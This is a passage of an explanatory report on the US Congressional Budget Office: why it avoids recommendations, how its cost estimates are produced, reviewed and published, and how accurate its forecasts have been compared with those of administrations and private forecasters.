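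More recent entries contain even less argument. In the 2020 edition, CBO's *Increase Excise Taxes on Tobacco Products* has the background, the proposed change and a table of estimates, but no arguments for or against it. The 2024 entries on crop insurance, Medicaid caps and the value-added tax also lack arguments, although CBO's *Budget Options*, a general guide to the series, still promises a discussion of pros and cons. CBO's *Options for Reducing the Deficit, 2023 to 2032* (2022) included some discussion for 17 large options, describing how each would affect households at different incomes and people's incentives to work, save and invest.

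That middle course probably fits the rule best. Saying that a tobacco tax falls most heavily on poorer families reports a finding. Listing the same fact as "an argument against" the tax begins to tell readers how to feel about it. Leaving the fact out, as the shortest entries do, deprives readers of information they need to judge the tax.

### Why a figure is easier to defend

At CBO's fortieth anniversary in 2015, Rivlin told current and former staff that avoiding recommendations had "allowed me and my successors to defend the CBO for 40 years". She meant defending it against a sceptical press and lawmakers upset by a score, according to Government Executive's *How the Congressional Budget Office Won Over Lawmakers* (2015).

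If CBO had recommended the tobacco tax in 2018, for example, a senator from a tobacco-growing state could have dismissed every later CBO estimate of a tobacco bill as advocacy. Even an honest analyst would have had an earlier position to defend. Because CBO took no position, the senator has to find something wrong with the estimate itself.

The rule also leaves both parties free to use the same work. At the anniversary event Tom Price, the Republican who chaired the House Budget Committee, praised CBO for documenting that Washington "spends well beyond its means". Chris Van Hollen, the committee's senior Democrat, said the two of them had enough to disagree about without fighting over projections. Neither had to accept the other's policies to praise the office. Less flatteringly, Burman has noticed that people criticise an analysis when it contradicts their talking points and cite the same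 source when it supports them.

The rule doesn't stop members of Congress from criticizing CBO's estimates. Dan Crippen, director from 1999 to 2003, recalled a committee chairman who disliked a score and said that he could choose a different restaurant when he went out to eat. Crippen replied, "Mr. Chairman, you are part owner of this restaurant." Douglas Holtz-Eakin, his successor, told staff to ignore members who complained about one estimate in order to influence the next.

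Most of the evidence that the rule works comes from people who ran or studied CBO and admire it, and we can't compare CBO with a version that made recommendations. Even Joyce counts the rule as only one of several sources of CBO's credibility. The rule is not enough by itself, since the Office of Technology Assessment also gave Congress options without recommendations and lost its funding in 1995.

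### How figures can still take sides

A set of options can have the same political effect as a recommendation. June O'Neill, who directed CBO in the late 1990s, recalled that the office was asked to price the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence system nicknamed Star Wars, without a specific bill to estimate. Her staff priced low, middle and high versions. Opponents seized on the high figure, and Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, complained that "CBO killed SDI".

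Douglas Elmendorf later cited the same danger to defend CBO's practice of giving one official figure for a bill. He argued that if the office published a high and a low estimate, some people would pick the high one and others the low one. That is a reasonable defence, but the practice means CBO must decide which figure will dominate the debate.

The choice of assumptions has a larger effect. By long-standing convention, CBO's cost estimates generally assume that a bill will leave the size of the economy unchanged. People who expect a tax cut or a research programme to raise growth will think the convention makes such a bill look too expensive. Holtz-Eakin told the House Budget Committee in *CBO Oversight* (2018) that "scoring is ultimately a judgment exercise". As director, he had to estimate the cost of federal support for terrorism insurance, and no model existed for pricing an unknown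 attack in an unknown place with an unknown weapon.

Holtz-Eakin and Joyce both answer that a score's main purpose is to rank competing proposals correctly. CBO therefore tries to apply the same assumptions to all of them, even where this makes a forecast less accurate. Joyce says the office knows its estimates will be wrong and tries to be wrong consistently. This consistency makes it hard for CBO to favour one health bill over a rival, but it helps less when an assumption counts against a whole class of policies, such as those whose benefits come through economic growth.

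Joyce concedes more to critics who say that cost estimates draw attention away from benefits. In the tobacco entry, for example, people living longer eventually adds to federal spending. Joyce thinks the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, would have looked different if Congress had paid less attention to its federal cost. He holds Congress responsible for this, since it can treat the estimate as one consideration among several. He also admits that CBO, like other budget offices, has a bias toward demanding more proof than a policy's supporters would like. For Joyce, a key sign of fairness is that angry phone calls come from both parties. Such calls are useful evidence against crude favouritism, but both parties can be angry at an office that treats only one of them fairly.

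Even the layout of arguments involves choices. In 2013, CBO's *Increase the Excise Tax on Cigarettes by 50 Cents per Pack* gave two arguments for the tax and two against. One objection was that people make many other unhealthy choices that the government does not tax. By 2018, CBO had moved that point into its discussion of the first argument in favour, which left two arguments for and one against, although the content had barely changed.

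Burman writes that a committee's chair or senior minority member must request CBO's studies, which limits the office's ability to pursue its own causes. But the options volumes all concern reducing deficits, and publishing them regularly keeps that goal in front of Congress, however neutrally CBO describes each option.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

CBO's warnings about debt show how the rule can limit its influence. In December 2018 the office projected that federal debt held by the public would reach 96 percent of gross domestic product by 2028. In 2022 it projected 110 percent by 2032, and in 2024 it projected 122 percent by 2034. Each time it wrote that lawmakers "would need to make significant policy changes" to put the budget on a sustainable path. This is as close as CBO comes to advice, but it follows the rule because CBO is only describing what a goal would require, and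 Congress is free to reject the goal. Part of the increase comes from the later end dates, but Congress had not made changes on the scale CBO described.

Joyce has suggested that CBO consider speaking out more about the fiscal imbalance, though he acknowledged this could damage its nonpartisan credibility. He thought it might be more useful to extend the ten-year baseline, so the long-term problem would appear in the figures Congress already uses. That would make the problem harder to overlook without CBO having to offer an opinion.

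Rivlin had left CBO 35 years earlier and was free to give her own views. In the same testimony that praised the rule, she told the Budget Committee to worry less about CBO and more about rising debt and "the total breakdown of the budget process". For directors in office, her remedy was clear writing. In 1975 she told her staff to write for an intelligent reader with no training in economics, and the following year she told Congress that information is useless if the decision-maker cannot understand it. Burman adds that journalists are happy to explain the policy implications that CBO leaves out.

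Clear writing matters less for a cost estimate, because points of order give the estimate consequences even if no one finds it persuasive. Peter Orszag, who left CBO to run the White House budget office, said that officials there tried to predict how CBO might analyse parts of President Obama's health plan. CBO didn't need to recommend anything to influence them. No comparable rule applies to the debt projections. A finding without such a rule, whether about the debt or an AI model, has an effect only if someone chooses to act on it.

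### An office that recommends and keeps count

Unlike CBO, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, makes recommendations. GAO (2026) reported 1,833 new ones in fiscal year 2025. The agency records what becomes of them, and one of its categories is "Closed – not implemented". In a review of the government's cross-agency goals, for instance, GAO reported that officials had carried out two of six recommendations, and it maintained that the White House budget office should fully address the rest.

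GAO also writes to department heads about the unfinished recommendations it considers most important. The Education Department had eight of these in May 2025. Legis1, a news site, reports that GAO later added three and that one was resolved, leaving ten. A department can ignore such a letter, but Congress and the press can see when it does.

Medicaid provider taxes show the difference between CBO and GAO. States tax hospitals and other health care providers to help pay their share of Medicaid, which brings in more federal money. In 2024 CBO estimated that three possible limits on these taxes would save between $48 billion and $612 billion over ten years, and expressed no preference. The 2025 tax and spending law then restricted the taxes. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) presents the restriction, estimated to save $191 billion over a decade, as an example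 of how GAO's work informed legislation. CBO had analysed the same idea in 2022 and 2024, but it could not present the new law as an achievement without implying that it had wanted Congress to pass it.

GAO can usually make recommendations without taking sides because an auditor starts from a goal Congress has already set, such as paying benefits only to people who qualify. CBO mostly deals with bills whose goals are still in dispute. The distinction is imperfect, since no Democrat voted for the 2025 law. GAO also reports the financial benefits of its work, $62.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, so it has an interest in seeing its advice adopted. CBO has no similar interest in whether a bill passes.

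An office could follow up on its findings as GAO does on its recommendations, without making recommendations itself. It could send a serious finding to the responsible official, ask for a written response by a fixed date, and publish whether one arrived. The official would still decide what to do, but could not ignore the finding without the public knowing.

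## How a cost estimate is made and reviewed

CBO gives no advice, so members who dislike its work have to dispute its numbers. The process that produces those numbers dates mostly from the 1970s. It usually starts when a committee votes to send a bill to the full House or Senate, because the law then requires a cost estimate for nearly every bill, even if no one has asked for one. Hadley (2018), then CBO's deputy director, told the House Budget Committee in *The Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* that the office had produced estimates for more than 95 percent of such bills over the previous decade.

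The committees responsible for a bill, the Budget Committees and party leaders can also ask for a published estimate at other stages. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), other members can email a draft to CBO and, if an analyst has time, will hear back by phone or email about the draft's likely effect on continuing programmes. Hadley explained that Congress wanted CBO to prioritise the legislation "likeliest to receive active consideration".

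### Reading the bill

Analysts estimate the cost of a bill as written, without adjusting for what its sponsors say they intended or guessing how Congress might amend it later. But many bills leave the details to the agency that will carry them out, so analysts have to predict what the agency will do. CBO (2025) gives the example of a 2019 bill that ordered the Department of Education to study the physical condition of every public school. The department could have made extensive site visits or relied mostly on existing information. After talking to experts, CBO assumed that the department would add surveys and a sample of inspections to existing data, which gave a lower cost than extensive site visits would have.

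CBO can also disagree with the agency a bill would affect. Another 2019 bill would have clarified that the Indian Health Service, which provides medical care to Native Americans, was responsible for everyone held in certain detention centres, wherever they normally lived. The service thought it might have to provide significantly more care, with longer clinic hours and more staff. After also consulting committee staff and the Bureau of Indian Affairs, CBO concluded that the bill would only clear up occasional confusion over who should treat inmates from elsewhere, and estimated no significant cost.

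CBO needs the freedom to interpret bills for itself because an agency may have its own reasons to read a bill broadly, such as wanting more money or hoping to avoid a new duty. Committee staff often work for the bill's supporters, so they aren't neutral either. The law requires CBO to describe the basis of each estimate, which at least lets the losing side see how CBO read the bill and dispute that reading.

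### Getting the data

Analysts use official statistics, household surveys and published research, and they talk to academics, industry groups and government officials. Federal law also requires departments and regulators to give the director any available material he considers necessary for the office's work.

Congress strengthened that right in September 2024. Until then, agencies could withhold material if disclosing it would break the law. Now they must supply it, with or without a written agreement, as long as CBO protects its confidentiality to the same degree the agency must. Any later law that narrows the right must refer to it expressly. The provision sets no penalty for an agency that refuses.

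Even so, CBO has lost data that it used for years. The Department of Education used to give it the incomes of people with student loans and Pell grants, which help students from poorer families. In summer 2024 the department began getting some of this information directly from the Internal Revenue Service. That put it under the confidentiality law for tax information, and CBO has no authority to see it for this purpose. Swagel told Congress in March 2026 that, starting that spring, the change would significantly reduce the office's ability to analyse student aid. Restoring access takes an act of Congress, and he had asked for an amendment a year earlier.

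The right also covers only what the government already holds, and the statute gives CBO no power to demand figures from private companies. In 2019 a bill proposed a royalty on gold, silver, copper and similar minerals from federal land, but the government did not collect full figures on how much the holders of mining claims produced there. CBO's analysts based their estimate on a report on gold production in Nevada, national production data and maps of mines.

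### Multiplying people by cost

In the basic calculation for a bill that creates or expands a benefit, analysts multiply the number of eligible people by the take-up rate (the share who will claim the benefit) and by the cost per person. They then subtract what the government would have spent anyway.

Estimating how many people are eligible can take several steps. In 2019 Congress extended disability benefits to more veterans who had served at sea near Vietnam, where the military had used the herbicide Agent Orange. CBO began with Defense Department figures on how many had served in the area. It then estimated how many had an illness that the government presumes Agent Orange caused, how many were still alive, how many already received a payment that might rise, and how many would qualify for the first time.

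The take-up rate depends on people's choices, and there is often little evidence about what they will choose. A 2020 bill would have given members of the armed forces longer to decide whether to pay into an education benefit. Under the existing rules, they had to decide soon after starting basic training, and some may have signed up for the benefit only to avoid missing their chance. CBO used limited information from federal agencies to estimate that 75 percent would still take part if they could decide later.

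An invented example shows how much such an assumption can matter. Suppose a federal programme buys hearing aids for some retired people and will spend $600 million a year under current law. A bill would widen it so that 2 million people qualify. Analysts expect half of them to use it, at $1,500 each per year. The wider programme would cost 2,000,000 × 0.5 × $1,500, or $1.5 billion a year. Subtracting the $600 million baseline leaves $900 million a year, or $9 billion over ten years. (A real estimate would also allow for changing prices and a slow start.)

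The low and high cases below change each assumption by an amount over which careful analysts could easily disagree.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 1.8 million | 2.0 million | 2.2 million |
| Take-up rate | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Yearly cost per user | $1,400 | $1,500 | $1,600 |
| Yearly cost of the wider programme | $1.01 billion | $1.50 billion | $2.11 billion |
| Less the baseline | $0.60 billion | $0.60 billion | $0.60 billion |
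| Score over ten years | $4.1 billion | $9.0 billion | $15.1 billion |

The high score is almost four times the low one. The three assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but take-up alone can change the score substantially. With the other assumptions at their middle values, the bill costs $6 billion at 40 percent take-up and $12 billion at 60 percent. An error of a fifth in the take-up rate changes the score by a third, because the baseline stays the same.

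Each percentage point of take-up adds $300 million over the decade. If the committee has $8 billion left under its spending ceiling, the bill fits at 46 percent take-up but exceeds the ceiling at 47. Research on similar benefits could hardly be precise enough to show which rate is right.

CBO would publish $9 billion, since it aims for the middle of the likely outcomes. Hadley explained that CBO has to give a single figure because budget resolutions set committees' limits as exact amounts. CBO tries to point out the most uncertain assumptions in the written estimate, but a member who reads only the total could easily miss how wide the range is.

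A 2023 bill would have reimbursed communities for responding to spills of hazardous materials from trains and trucks. CBO used Transportation Department records to estimate about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or roughly $18 million a year. It expected most spills to cost less than the average and the worst to cost several times more, so spending could vary considerably from year to year.

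The baseline can be wrong too. In 2022 a review of the food basket that determines food aid, combined with the yearly inflation adjustment, raised the basket's cost by about 23 percent. CBO expected reviews in 2027 and 2032 to raise it again and included those increases in its baseline. A 2024 bill would have limited future increases to inflation, so its estimated savings depended on reviews that had not yet happened.

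The calculation leaves out some real costs. By convention, a score usually excludes interest on any extra borrowing. It normally excludes effects on the wider economy too, but CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a House rule that requires estimates to include them, where practicable, for bills that would change spending or revenue by at least 0.25 percent of gross domestic product in any year. That threshold was roughly $80 billion in 2026. The 2025 tax and spending law met the test, but few other bills have.

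### When the bill changes a tax

Suppose the sponsors of the hearing-aid bill decide to pay for it with a higher payroll tax. CBO still estimates the spending, but the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation must estimate the revenue from the tax. CBO estimates revenue from customs duties, most fees and fines, and payments from the Federal Reserve.

CBO and the Joint Committee's staff can each estimate part of a single policy. For the climate measures in the 2022 reconciliation bill, the Joint Committee's staff estimated the tax credits for clean energy and CBO estimated the grants. When a tax change would affect a spending programme, or the reverse, the two staffs work out the combined effect together. They often do this for health insurance, which the government subsidises through both taxes and spending. The Joint Committee's staff start from CBO's economic and budget projections, so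 both parts of an estimate use the same economic assumptions.

CBO's reputation therefore depends partly on people whom its director does not hire or supervise. The Joint Committee's staff are also nonpartisan, but they work closely with legislators, helping the tax committees develop bills and later writing the official histories of those bills. If they made a serious mistake, CBO would have to publish it in its own estimate.

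### Review and release

Several people at different levels of CBO review each estimate before publication to check that it is sound, clear, impartial and consistent with the office's other work. An analyst can't choose a convenient inflation rate for one bill, because every estimate has to fit the same economic projections.

Outside experts review CBO's longer reports, but the office does not describe a similar review for each cost estimate. With hundreds of estimates a year and votes approaching, there would rarely be time for one. Many people can be involved when the deadline is looser. The 2025 guide to uncertainty that described the school and veterans' bills lists two authors, 14 colleagues who commented, a fact-checker, a final reviewer, an editor and three outside readers. Two of the outside readers had worked at CBO, so they were probably better at finding technical mistakes than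 at questioning the office's habits.

CBO sends a finished estimate to the bill's sponsor, the leaders of both parties on the relevant committees, and the Budget Committees. CBO says that they all receive it at the same time and that it posts the estimate on its public website right afterwards. The sponsor has no chance to ask for changes or prepare a response before opponents see the estimate.

The rules differ slightly for longer reports, which go to the member who requested them 24 hours before everyone else. If that member withdraws the request when the work is substantially complete, CBO publishes the report anyway, so a committee chair cannot cancel a nearly finished study because its findings are unwelcome.

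### Estimates of secret drafts

Much of CBO's influence comes while a bill is still a private draft. Committee staff send possible versions of the bill to CBO analysts and receive informal estimates, which go through less review than formal ones. CBO keeps the figures and the name of the committee confidential until the proposal becomes public.

The committee working on hearing aids has $8 billion to spend. If CBO privately estimates its first draft at $9 billion, staff can ask about alternatives. Charging each user $200 a year would lower the estimate to $7 billion, even if the charge deterred no one. The committee might also learn that the idea costs too much and drop it without embarrassment. Hadley said members need this freedom to change their proposals before anyone else sees them. If every rough idea and its cost became public, staff would probably ask fewer questions and find problems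 later.

The same service helps sponsors find ways to lower a score without improving the bill. If the programme started two years later, its ten-year score would fall to $7.2 billion, although each year of operation would cost the same. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, noted in *CBO Needs Resources Reforms to Fulfill Its Role* (2022) that lawmakers often ask for informal estimates to get a favourable score.

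Secrecy also makes pressure harder to see, because a committee aide can push an analyst to assume that fewer eligible people will use a program without anyone outside the conversation knowing. Access is unequal too, because CBO gives committees priority over individual members. A majority may have tested a dozen versions of a bill before the minority learns that it exists. During work on recent reconciliation bills, CBO sometimes shared committees' estimates with congressional leaders and the Budget Committees, but only when the committees involved agreed.

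CBO keeps preliminary information about a proposal confidential only until the proposal is public. After that, anyone who asks can have it. A proposal counts as public once it has been introduced as a bill or its sponsors have discussed it publicly in some detail, so a senator who explains a plan on television can't expect CBO to keep its cost secret.

The later formal estimate also discourages analysts from giving a committee an unduly low figure in private, because they would have to repeat it under full review or explain the change. This works less well when Congress moves quickly. If debate begins before the formal estimate is ready, CBO sometimes publishes preliminary results based on what committee or leadership staff told it the bill would do. CBO states how this differs from a full review of the text, but members may have to rely on the rougher figure when they vote.

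### Rules for staff and advisers

Because much of this work happens in private, its quality depends heavily on the analysts. Most are economists and policy analysts with advanced degrees, and many have spent years on the same subject. CBO follows the legal rule to hire on fitness without regard to party. For most jobs, it also considers whether candidates can work impartially and whether others will see them as free from political bias.

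Those two requirements can conflict, because a highly visible political record could make even a fair-minded economist unsuitable. CBO deals with this partly by limiting employees' political activities and barring financial conflicts of interest. An analyst working on drug prices, for instance, should not stand to gain from a drug company's profits. These rules make it harder for critics to dismiss an estimate by pointing to its author's campaign work or investments, though they can't remove private opinions.

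CBO also has two outside panels, one of economists and one of health experts, that meet periodically to advise on its methods and forecasts. It publishes the members' names. When choosing members and weighing their advice, CBO considers any substantial political activity or financial interests that could influence their views or appear to. This standard is looser than the rules for staff, which is sensible because many people who know an industry well have worked for it or been paid by it.

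CBO names the members of its advisory panels, so critics can check whether one school of thought dominates. The lists are less useful for judging a particular estimate, because analysts also consult many other people informally, including industry representatives who may want a certain answer. CBO takes sole responsibility for its findings, so it can't defend a bad estimate by saying that an eminent adviser agreed with it.

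### The queue in 2026

Estimating the cost of a complex proposal can take several weeks if analysts have to consult experts, build a model and obtain data, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports*. Committees have been approving bills faster than the office can estimate their costs.

CBO (2026) reported in January that it was preparing 270 estimates at the end of 2025, nearly all for bills that committees had approved. It published 263 in the first three months of 2026, up from 166 in the previous three. The queue still grew to 282 by 31 March, according to CBO's next quarterly report (2026). Clearing it at the faster rate would have taken just over three months, even with no new bills. CBO had only 80 such estimates in progress in March 2023, but committees had had little time to approve bills because a new Congress had started that January.

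CBO lists the bills awaiting estimates by number, title and committee. One bill would make Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, cover new cancer screening tests. It was on both the December and March lists, so it waited at least three months. A bill to ease rules on lower-risk banks was on the December list and had its estimate by the end of March. The lists do not include expected completion dates for the remaining estimates.

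Bills that reach the floor nearly always have an estimate by then, so the long delays fall mainly on bills that congressional leaders have not scheduled. Without an official cost to show colleagues, their sponsors may find it harder to win support for a vote. The order in which CBO prepares estimates could also be used to quietly help or harm a bill. Publishing the queue does not prevent that, but it lets sponsors see when CBO has passed over their bills.

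Swagel expected CBO to produce 900 estimates in 2026 for bills that create or change programmes, about 16 percent more than in 2025, with slightly fewer staff. The office has been using more assistant analysts, who can move between subjects when demand rises. In April he told senators that "there's way more requests for cost estimates than we can provide", according to Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026). He hoped AI tools would help CBO clear more of the backlog. They may speed up the modelling and drafting, but they will help less when an analyst is waiting for another agency's data.

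## What the office publishes about its methods and errors

The analysts who work through that queue also have to explain their methods to outsiders. CBO told members of the House Budget Committee in written replies that it has no separate team for this and that almost all of its staff spend some time on it (*Answers to Questions for the Record*, 2026). The office also publishes reviews of its own errors, and its critics take much of their evidence from them.

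### What outsiders can see

Many cost estimates have a section headed "Basis of Estimate", which sets out the assumptions, reasoning, methods and data behind the figure. For the invented hearing-aid bill, it would give the number of eligible people, the take-up rate and the cost per user. A reader who expected 60 percent take-up instead of 50 could recalculate the cost.

CBO also publishes data behind its baseline. In its annual transparency report to Congress, CBO (2026) counted 51 data files released in 2025. The file on food aid, for example, gives projected enrolment, average benefits and the unemployment rate, so a critic of the total can look for the assumption behind it. CBO also estimates the budgetary effect of the places where the law makes its baseline depart from current law. In January 2025, those departures accounted for $3.1 trillion of the deficits projected for 2026 to 2035,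 before interest.

By April 2026 the office had 25 collections of code, data and documentation on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. They included ten models posted that February, one of which projects the budgetary effects of tariffs. For people who don't write code, the office offers simpler tools, such as one that shows how a change in spending would affect the government's interest costs.

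When CBO updates its baseline, it sorts the changes into three groups. Legislative changes come from new laws, economic changes from a new economic forecast, and technical changes from everything else. If the projected deficit rises, readers can see how much of the increase Congress caused. The technical group is less informative because it can include changes as different as new data on hospital visits and a correction to a model.

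The office also corrects its mistakes openly. In March 2026 it reposted its main budget report of the year with a list of corrections at the end (CBO 2026), and a day later it replaced a data file that had wrong values for two variables.

The annual transparency report lists 11 kinds of activity, some of them ordinary communication, such as testifying and drawing infographics. It also shows how late some explanations arrive. Congress passed its large tax and spending law in July 2025, and CBO (2026) described the key methods behind its estimate of the law's economic effects in a paper the following February. Outside economists can learn from that paper, but it came too late to inform the vote.

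### What stays closed

CBO uses tax records, health records and business information that laws or agreements forbid it to release. Sometimes it must also withhold a model that uses this data, because someone could combine the model with CBO's published projections to work out the confidential inputs. Independent researchers would need their own legal access to the same data, and CBO has suggested that Congress could make that easier.

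Other work is hard to publish because it is largely judgement. Rivlin told the House Budget Committee in 2018 that critics seemed to imagine a "vast storehouse" of finished models. For untried policies, she said, analysts often had to reason by analogy from fragments of data about vaguely similar programmes. Releasing the spreadsheet behind such an estimate would show which take-up rate the analyst chose, but not whether another careful analyst would have chosen the same one.

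CBO also gives less information about uncertainty than some members want. It publishes ranges for its economic forecasts, but generally not for its cost estimates. For example, CBO (2026) estimated roughly a two-thirds chance that economic growth in 2026 would be between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. Representative Lloyd Smucker asked why CBO did not label its projections as high, moderate or low confidence, as intelligence agencies do. CBO replied that calculating ranges would substantially delay its estimates, and that data on the likelihood of different outcomes are scarcer than data on average outcomes. This is a reasonable argument against calculated ranges, but it does not address the simpler labels Smucker suggested.

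### Two ways to measure error

The error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. For n forecasts with errors e₁, e₂ and so on up to eₙ:

- Bias = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) ÷ n
- Mean absolute error = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) ÷ n

The vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. Suppose an office makes five yearly forecasts of revenue, in billions of dollars.

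| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 100 | +4 | 4 |
| 2 | 108 | 110 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 115 | +5 | 5 |
| 4 | 117 | 120 | −3 | 3 |
| 5 | 126 | 125 | +1 | 1 |
| Average | | | +1 | 3 |

The office's forecasts miss by $3 billion on average, but the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel out, leaving a bias of $1 billion. A rival that forecast $3 billion too much every year would have the same mean absolute error but three times the bias. Readers could correct the rival's forecasts by subtracting $3 billion, and they would have good reason to ask why it always erred in the same direction.

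CBO reports both measures. It also reports the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives more weight to large misses. In 2023 that error was 1.2 percentage points for CBO's past five-year growth forecasts. CBO used it to estimate a two-thirds chance that growth would average between 0.6 and 3.1 percent over the next five years, with a central forecast of 1.9 percent.

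### The record on the economy

CBO (2023) compared its forecasts with those of successive administrations and with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The table covers forecasts of the first two years, with figures in percentage points. CBO makes one such forecast each winter, so the samples range from 38 forecasts for the 10-year interest rate to 42 for growth and unemployment.

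| Forecast | Years | CBO: bias / mean absolute error | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, after inflation | 1980–2021 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.3 / 1.1 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | 1980–2021 | 0.0 / 0.7 | −0.1 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 0.7 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1981–2021 | 0.1 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
| 3-month interest rate | 1981–2021 | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.3 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.9 |
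| 10-year interest rate | 1984–2021 | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.7 |

CBO's typical errors are almost the same size as other forecasters'. The clearest difference is in forecasts of economic growth. In 40 five-year forecasts made from 1979 to 2018, administrations overestimated growth by an average of 0.5 percentage points a year, compared with 0.2 for CBO and 0.1 for Blue Chip. An extra half point of growth a year makes the economy about 2.5 percent larger after five years, which makes any budget look healthier. Some of the gap may arise because an administration assumes that Congress will adopt its policies, while CBO assumes that current law will continue.

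Administrations forecast interest rates more accurately than CBO did. CBO's five-year forecasts of the 3-month rate were too high by an average of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the administration's. Private forecasts were too high by 1.3 points, so CBO's error looks more like a mistake common to professional economists than a political one.

CBO (2025) repeated the comparison in July 2025 and added another private benchmark, the Survey of Professional Forecasters. It traced its largest errors to events that other forecasters had also missed, including recessions, changes in oil prices and the long fall in interest rates. The White House's Office of Management and Budget also publishes a comparison of past administrations' errors with those of CBO and Blue Chip.

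### The record on the budget

Every winter CBO compares the budget of the fiscal year just ended with the projection it made before that year began. It adjusts the old projection for laws passed in the meantime, using the cost estimates made at the time, so any error in those estimates counts as part of the projection error.

The table's 2022 result comes from CBO's *Accuracy of Projections*, the 2023 result from its report on that year, and the remaining results from later reviews. A plus sign means the projection was too high.

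| Fiscal year | Revenue | Spending | Deficit, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −10% | −5% | +0.8% |
| 2023 | +11% | −9% | −3.9% |
| 2024 | −1% | −6% | −1.1% |
| 2025 | −6% | −2% | +0.7% |

The absolute errors in CBO's deficit projections average 1.6 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) over these four years, compared with 1.1 percent for 1985 to 2024. Most of the excess comes from 2023, when CBO projected a deficit of $1.0 trillion and the actual deficit was twice that. CBO underestimated spending in all four years. Four years are too few to establish a lasting bias, but CBO should be able to explain why it underestimated spending each time.

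The size of CBO's 2025 error depends on whether customs duties are included. CBO had projected $76 billion in duties, but the government collected $195 billion because President Trump raised tariffs (CBO 2026). CBO doesn't try to predict unusual changes in executive policy, but by convention it counts their effects as errors. Its deficit projection was too high by 0.7 percent of GDP, or 0.3 percent without customs duties. CBO published both figures, so readers can judge the forecast without the tariffs, and the office can't improve its long-run record by redefining error after a bad year.

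CBO's projections become less accurate the further ahead they extend. In a 2020 review, CBO found that its revenue projections for the coming fiscal year had a mean absolute error of 4.9 percent. On average, they were too high by 1.2 percent for that year and by 5.6 percent for the sixth year. CBO (2024) found that deficit projections made from 1984 to 2023 also tended to be too high. Near-term errors were similar in size to the administration's.

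These reviews test the baseline more than the scores of individual bills, which are much harder to check. After the 2022 climate and tax law, CBO estimated that extra money for tax enforcement would raise $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. Representative Andrew Clyde compared this with the $1.3 billion the Treasury had announced and called it a serious error. CBO replied that the $1.3 billion covered only particular campaigns against wealthy people who had not filed returns or paid their debts. The Internal Revenue Service had not tracked everything the new money brought in. CBO had already lowered its projections in February 2024, partly because the service was slow to hire and train auditors. The original figure was therefore probably too high, but nobody can say by how much.

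### The Affordable Care Act as a test

Better data are available for the Affordable Care Act, which was fiercely contested in Congress and beyond. The act required most Americans to have health insurance, created marketplaces where people could buy subsidised insurance, and extended Medicaid to more people on low incomes. CBO's March 2010 estimate can be compared with what happened.

| Measure | CBO, March 2010 | Later figure |
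|---|---|---|
| People covered through the marketplaces in 2016 | 21 million | About 10 million |
| People under 65 without insurance in 2016 | 21 million | About 28 million |
| Net federal cost of expanding coverage, 2015–2019 | $710 billion | $506 billion (CBO's revised projection, March 2015) |

Part of the gap came from a Supreme Court ruling in June 2012 that made Medicaid expansion optional for states. The law had in effect required every state to expand the program, but 19 still had not done so by the end of 2016. A month after the ruling, CBO estimated that by 2022 it would lead to 6 million fewer people in Medicaid, 3 million more in the marketplaces and 3 million more without insurance. Based on that estimate, the ruling explains perhaps 3 million of the 7 million additional uninsured people in 2016.

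The ruling should have raised marketplace enrolment, because some people shut out of Medicaid bought subsidised plans. Allowing for that, CBO overestimated marketplace enrolment by closer to 14 million than 11 million. More employers kept offering insurance than CBO had expected, so fewer workers needed the marketplaces. CBO also later reduced its estimate of how strongly the requirement to hold insurance affected people's decisions.

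The projected cost fell because fewer people received subsidies, fewer states expanded Medicaid and health costs grew more slowly than expected. The lower figure is still a projection, so it shows how CBO's view had changed by 2015, not the final cost.

Changes in the law prevent a fair test of CBO's original marketplace enrollment projections after 2018. Congress removed the penalty for going without insurance starting in 2019 and enlarged the subsidies in 2021. About 24 million people signed up for 2025, the number CBO had originally projected for 2019, but under different rules. The enrollment count is also uncertain. CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation estimate that in 2024 the equivalent of 1.6 million full-year marketplace enrollees also had Medicaid, up from 300,000 in 2019. Some of these people may not have known about their marketplace plan because an insurance broker had enrolled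 them fraudulently.

CBO correctly predicted that the law would greatly reduce the number of uninsured people, but its estimate of how many would use the marketplaces was badly wrong. It also overestimated the cost of the expansion, which is evidence against the idea that it skewed its estimates in the law's favor.

### Tests by outsiders

CBO chose the measures in its own reviews, so independent studies are a useful check. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) examines official forecasts from 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balances by 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. CBO has tended to overestimate deficits instead, which is a reassuring sign that political optimism does not skew its forecasts, though some of its pessimism probably came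 from overestimating interest rates.

In *Institutional Design versus Reputational Effects on Bureaucratic Performance*, Krause and Douglas (2005) compared projections from US agencies with different degrees of protection from politicians to see whether legal independence explains such differences. They found little sign that the better protected agencies forecast better, and argued that agencies' concern for their professional reputation was a stronger explanation. This fits CBO. Either chamber of Congress can dismiss its director, and its typical errors are close to those of the president's economists.

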